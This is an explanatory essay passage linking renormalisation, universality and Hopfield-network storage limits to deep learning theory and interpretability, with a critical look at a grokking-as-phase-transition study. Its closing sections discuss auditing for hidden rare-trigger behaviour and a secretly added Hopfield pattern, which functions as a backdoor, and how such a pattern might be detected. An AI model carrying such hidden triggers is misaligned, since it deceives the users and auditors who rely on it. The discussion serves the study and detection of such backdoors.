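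On a flat square grid, unlike in the chain, removing spins also creates couplings between more distant spins, so the calculation needs approximations. Lars Onsager solved the grid exactly by another method in 1944. Below a critical $K$ of about 0.44, distant spins are nearly independent, as in the chain. Above it, most of the spins line up. Each spin follows the same rule in the chain and the grid, so someone who studied only how one spin responds to a neighbour could not tell whether the whole would magnetise.

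This supports Anderson's argument, but it is also derived from the parts. The calculation doesn't require following individual spins, but it starts from them and how they are connected. Statistical physics is therefore an awkward precedent for ignoring the parts altogether.

### Why most details stop mattering

In the *renormalisation group*, physicists repeatedly coarse-grain a system and rescale each result so that it can be compared with the last. Kenneth Wilson turned this into a general method in the early 1970s, and it explains some of the strange behaviour seen at phase transitions.

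Heating a liquid and its vapour in a sealed container brings their densities closer together until they become equal at a critical temperature $T_c$. Near $T_c$, the difference in density is proportional to $(T_c-T)^\beta$, with $\beta$ about 0.33, so reducing $T_c-T$ by a factor of eight halves the density difference. The exponent is the same for xenon, carbon dioxide and water, although their molecules are very different. The magnetisation of magnets whose atoms can point only along one axis also falls to zero with this exponent, as it does in the three-dimensional Ising model. Physicists call this agreement *universality*.

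Suppose two materials near their critical points have slightly different couplings. Each step of coarse-graining multiplies a difference between them by a factor that depends on the kind of difference. If the factor is 0.5, only about a thousandth of the difference remains after ten steps. If it is 1.5, the difference grows about 58-fold. Physicists call the first kind of difference *irrelevant* and the second *relevant*. Most details of a material are irrelevant, so very different materials end up with the same large-scale description. That description usually depends on only a few properties, including the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the parts and how far the system is from its critical point.

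"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the exponents. Explaining why the critical temperature is about 17°C for xenon and 374°C for water requires the molecular details that don't affect the exponents. As with Kitcher's account of inheritance, the right amount of detail depends on the question. Universality also holds only near certain transitions, so anyone who uses it to justify ignoring most of a network's details first has to show that the network is near such a transition.

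### The storage limit of a Hopfield network

In 1982 John Hopfield described a neural network that physicists could study with the mathematics of spins. His network is a memory. It has $N$ neurons, each in a state $S_i$ of +1 or −1, and it stores $p$ patterns, where $\xi_i^\mu$ is the state of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$. The weight between two neurons is

$$J_{ij} = \frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{p}\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu,$$

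so neurons that agree in most patterns encourage each other to agree, and neurons that usually differ push each other apart. To recall a pattern, a user starts the network from a damaged version of it. The neurons then update one at a time, each taking the sign of $\sum_j J_{ij}S_j$, and if the damage is slight they usually settle close to the original.

Hopfield estimated from simulations that such a network could store between 0.1 and 0.2 patterns per neuron. Other researchers had proved that the patterns stored in a network of $N$ neurons are perfectly stable only if there are fewer than $N/(2\ln N)$ of them, a limit that shrinks toward zero patterns per neuron as the network grows. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, showed that the two claims were compatible, because the network can store far more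 patterns if a few neurons in each are allowed to be wrong.

The input to each neuron contains a signal from the pattern it should recall and noise from all the others. Let $\alpha = p/N$, and let $m$ be the overlap between the network's state and the right pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall. In a very large network without random updates, the signal has size $m$ and the noise has variance $\alpha r$, where

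$$m = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\alpha r}}\right),\qquad r = \frac{1}{(1-C)^2},\qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\alpha r}}\;e^{-m^2/2\alpha r}.$$

The first equation gives the overlap that remains when noise flips some of the neurons. The other two describe feedback, in which wrong neurons send wrong signals to the rest, adding noise that produces more errors. When $\alpha$ is 0.138, this feedback has raised the noise variance by about half, and roughly 1.5 per cent of neurons are wrong. Above 0.138, the equations have no solution with $m$ greater than zero, so memory fails abruptly. According to the theory, a network of 1,000 neurons can store about 138 patterns with about 15 neurons wrong in each, compared with 72 patterns if every neuron must be right.

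Amit and colleagues found this limit without tracking individual neurons. They treated the patterns as random and averaged the network's free energy over every possible choice of patterns. This kind of randomness is called *quenched disorder* because it stays fixed while the neurons change. Physicists had developed methods for handling it in spin glasses, materials in which each pair of atoms has its own fixed coupling. One of these, the *replica method*, calculates the average using several hypothetical copies of the same system. Amit and colleagues assumed that all the copies behave alike. They acknowledged that this assumption is wrong at zero temperature, but expected the true limit to be only slightly higher than 0.138.

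This is probably the best example of a useful result about a neural network that would have been hard to reach by studying its components one at a time. Someone could watch neurons flip in one network for years without learning why every large network of this type fails at the same load. But Amit and colleagues knew exactly how the weights depended on the patterns, and nobody has such a formula for a trained language model. The limit is also specific to Hopfield's rule, since Elizabeth Gardner showed in 1988 that the best possible weights could store up to two random patterns per neuron.

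### The case for a mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues cite five kinds of progress to argue that a similar theory, which they call *learning mechanics*, is emerging for modern networks. It would mostly use averages and other summary statistics to describe how training changes a network, and it would make numerical predictions that experiments can test.

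The first is a set of simplified networks whose training people can solve exactly. Suppose a network with two layers and no nonlinear functions must multiply its input by $s$, and that its two weights start out equal. Their product $u$ then follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

If $u$ starts at 0.001, it reaches half its target after 1.04 units of time when $s=4$ and 3.45 units when $s=1$. By the time the stronger pattern is half learned, the weaker one has reached less than 1 per cent of its target. Larger networks of this type also learn a task's strongest patterns first, in distinct stages. Ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complex ones.

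The second is the study of infinitely large networks, which are often easier to analyse than finite ones, just as a gas is easier to analyse if it has infinitely many molecules. Theorists found that the internal representations of a very wide network barely change during training if the output layer's starting weights shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, but that the network learns new features if they shrink in proportion to one over the width.

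The third is a collection of simple empirical laws. One concerns *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) in its most curved direction. On the loss $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, which has sharpness $\lambda$, a training step of size $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.01$, a sharpness of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, and $x$ shrinks. A sharpness of 210 gives −1.1, and $x$ swings back and forth ever more widely. The boundary is $2/\eta$, or 200. When researchers train real networks on all the data at each step, sharpness usually climbs to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near it. Theorists have explained that it stops there because the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, but they have not yet explained quantitatively why it climbs in realistic networks.

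The fourth has already helped developers. The best training settings normally change as a model gets wider, and searching for them in a large model takes a lot of compute. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same at every width, which lets developers find it with a small model. Their derivation assumes infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

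Some regularities recur in very different networks. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues compare such findings to universality in physics, but the comparison is loose because nobody has derived these regularities from a phase transition that makes the differences between the networks irrelevant. They also note that evidence of similar internal representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

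The paper acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict, without first measuring it, how fast a model's error will fall as its size or the amount of data grows. It also acknowledges that each solvable model with realistic nonlinearity captures only one aspect of training. Its title is therefore a forecast, because the theories so far are partial, though some are very good.

Simon and colleagues see mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and their own subject, learning mechanics, as its physics. They expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to explain what a feature means. But it could establish when interpretability researchers' assumptions hold, such as that features are directions or that only a few are active at once. It could also explain how circuits form during training, much as evolution explains how organisms came to have their parts. In return, interpretability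 gives theorists specific phenomena to explain. For example, the proof by He and colleagues that training drives neurons towards single representations grew out of a dispute over what reverse-engineered networks had learned.

### Renormalisation for interpretability

Simon and colleagues mostly want to explain training. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) proposes applying renormalisation to the internals of a trained model. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues want methods that find natural scales in a network, identify which features matter at each scale, and show when finer detail can safely be ignored. The last aim is the most ambitious, because current methods usually discard detail without bounding how much it could matter.

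Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the coarse-graining that a network does from the coarse-graining that researchers impose on it. Their clearest example of the first is a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step. It sets the overall composition while the noise is high and adds textures and edges as the noise falls, so the noise level acts as a scale. Researchers impose the second kind when they choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, since latents split as the dictionary grows. Greenspan and colleagues think researchers should match the resolution of their tools to the finest detail the network has learned. If that were possible, it could determine how large a dictionary should be.

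The main obstacle is deciding which parts of a network are close together. A spin has neighbours in space, so physicists know which spins to merge. In a language model, closeness could mean nearby words, similar meanings or similar activations, and these definitions can disagree. Greenspan and colleagues warn that merging the wrong parts could produce a description that nobody can interpret. They don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. Their paper is a research agenda, and they haven't yet shown that such a method finds anything in a language model that existing methods miss.

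Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, study idealised inputs whose probability depends only on their distance from the origin. They prove that, once training reaches its optimum, the parameters describing the network's final features equal those that renormalising the data would produce. In earlier work they used the Ising chain as data, and the corresponding coupling went to zero, just as $K$ does when we remove spins. But the new theorem assumes that training leaves certain correlations in the network's output unchanged, as renormalisation would, which is close to assuming that training resembles renormalisation.

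### Grokking as a phase transition

In the most detailed test of renormalisation on trained networks, Chen and colleagues trained 30 networks with 500 hidden neurons each to add on a clock face of 97 hours. All of them grokked, reaching 99 per cent accuracy on unseen sums between passes 170 and 182 through the data. The researchers treated this sudden improvement as a phase transition, with the amount of training corresponding to temperature and weight decay to a magnetic field.

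The researchers first had to give the neurons positions, so they calculated how strongly each pair interacts in its effect on the training error and arranged the neurons in a line with strongly interacting ones close together. They then merged neighbouring pairs, which left 250 blocks, and compared the interactions before and after merging at 65 combinations of training time and weight decay. Merging increased small differences by a factor of about 1.6 in each of two directions. The researchers used standard formulas to calculate five exponents from these two factors, then compared the exponents with direct measurements on the networks.

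| What the exponent describes | From merging neurons | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in training error between runs | 0.556 | 0.549 |
| Change in the total size of the weights | 0.503 | 0.545 |
| Variation in that size between runs | 0.438 | 0.480 |
| How the transition sharpens on larger clock faces | 1.444 | 1.400 |
| Response to weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 |

The differences are between 1.2 and 9.7 per cent, which is a striking match, but there are reasons for caution. All five predictions come from two fitted numbers, so they aren't five independent successes. For the first three rows, the researchers made each direct measurement over its own stretch of training, during which the distance from the transition changed only about threefold. Many curves look like power laws over so short a range, as biologists learned from the argument over scale-free networks. The variation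 in the size of the weights peaked at pass 118, but the researchers placed the transition at pass 145. Finite physical systems can show such shifts too, but the gap leaves some freedom in choosing where to centre the transition.

The neurons are arranged in a line, like the spins in an Ising chain, which has no phase transition. That result depends on spins influencing only their near neighbours. Here, the closest pairs of neurons interact only about twice as strongly as the most distant ones, so the result doesn't rule out a transition. But this small difference also makes distance much less meaningful than it is in a magnet.

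Chen and colleagues acknowledge that 30 training runs are not samples from a system in thermal equilibrium, and that terms such as "temperature" are therefore only effective descriptions. They also cite a rival account in which grokking is a first-order transition, like water boiling, where properties jump and exponents of this kind normally don't apply. An independent team could help decide between the two accounts by repeating the measurements on larger networks and other tasks. Even if Chen and colleagues are right, their account covers only how the network comes to be able to add. It doesn't explain the trigonometry the network uses to add, which Nanda and colleagues' circuit describes.

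### Molecules, weights and a single model

A gas has a simple large-scale description partly because its molecules are interchangeable. If we shuffled the velocities of the molecules in a room, the pressure would stay the same. Shuffling the weights of a trained network keeps the same collection of numbers but destroys what the network learned. We therefore learn far less about a network from its average weight than about a gas from the average energy of its molecules.

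Physicists have long studied systems whose parts are not interchangeable. In a spin glass, every pair of atoms has its own coupling, and shuffling the couplings would change which arrangements are stable. The same is true of a Hopfield network. Yet in large systems of this kind, quantities such as the energy per spin are nearly the same for almost every sample, which physicists call *self-averaging*. A theory that averages over many networks can then give the right values of these quantities for a single network. This is a good reply to the objection that weights, unlike molecules, are not interchangeable.

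However, some quantities vary from sample to sample no matter how large the samples are. Giorgio Parisi and others showed in the 1980s that this is true of how the stable states in some spin glasses resemble one another. The disorder in these theories is also random, whereas the weights of a trained network reflect the structure of its data. Theorists have begun to use more realistic data, but Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data as an open problem.

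The behaviour that matters to an auditor may also be rare. Suppose a model behaves normally except on one prompt in a million, where its prediction error is 10 units higher. Its average error rises by only 0.00001, so no theory of average error would reveal the problem. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics favours accurate average-case predictions over strict worst-case bounds. They argue that it can still help with safety indirectly, by giving interpretability firmer foundations.

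Greenspan and colleagues answer more directly, since they want limits on how much the discarded detail can affect the result. But a detail counts as relevant in renormalisation if it grows under coarse-graining, regardless of how much people care about it. A hidden response to one rare phrase could shrink at every step of coarse-graining and still be the only thing an auditor wanted to find. The method would have to measure a detail's relevance by its effect on dangerous behaviour, and Greenspan and colleagues list the search for suitable measurements among their open questions.

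A Hopfield network illustrates the limits of auditing with a theory of typical networks. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons is meant to store 100 patterns and someone secretly adds one more. The load rises from 0.100 to 0.101, and all the predictions of Amit and colleagues' theory barely change. But the network will now complete the secret pattern whenever its input is close enough to that pattern. An auditor who knew Hopfield's rule could detect the addition from the weights, because the number of independent rows in the matrix $J$ normally equals the number of stored patterns. To learn what the extra pattern was, the auditor would have to analyse that particular matrix.
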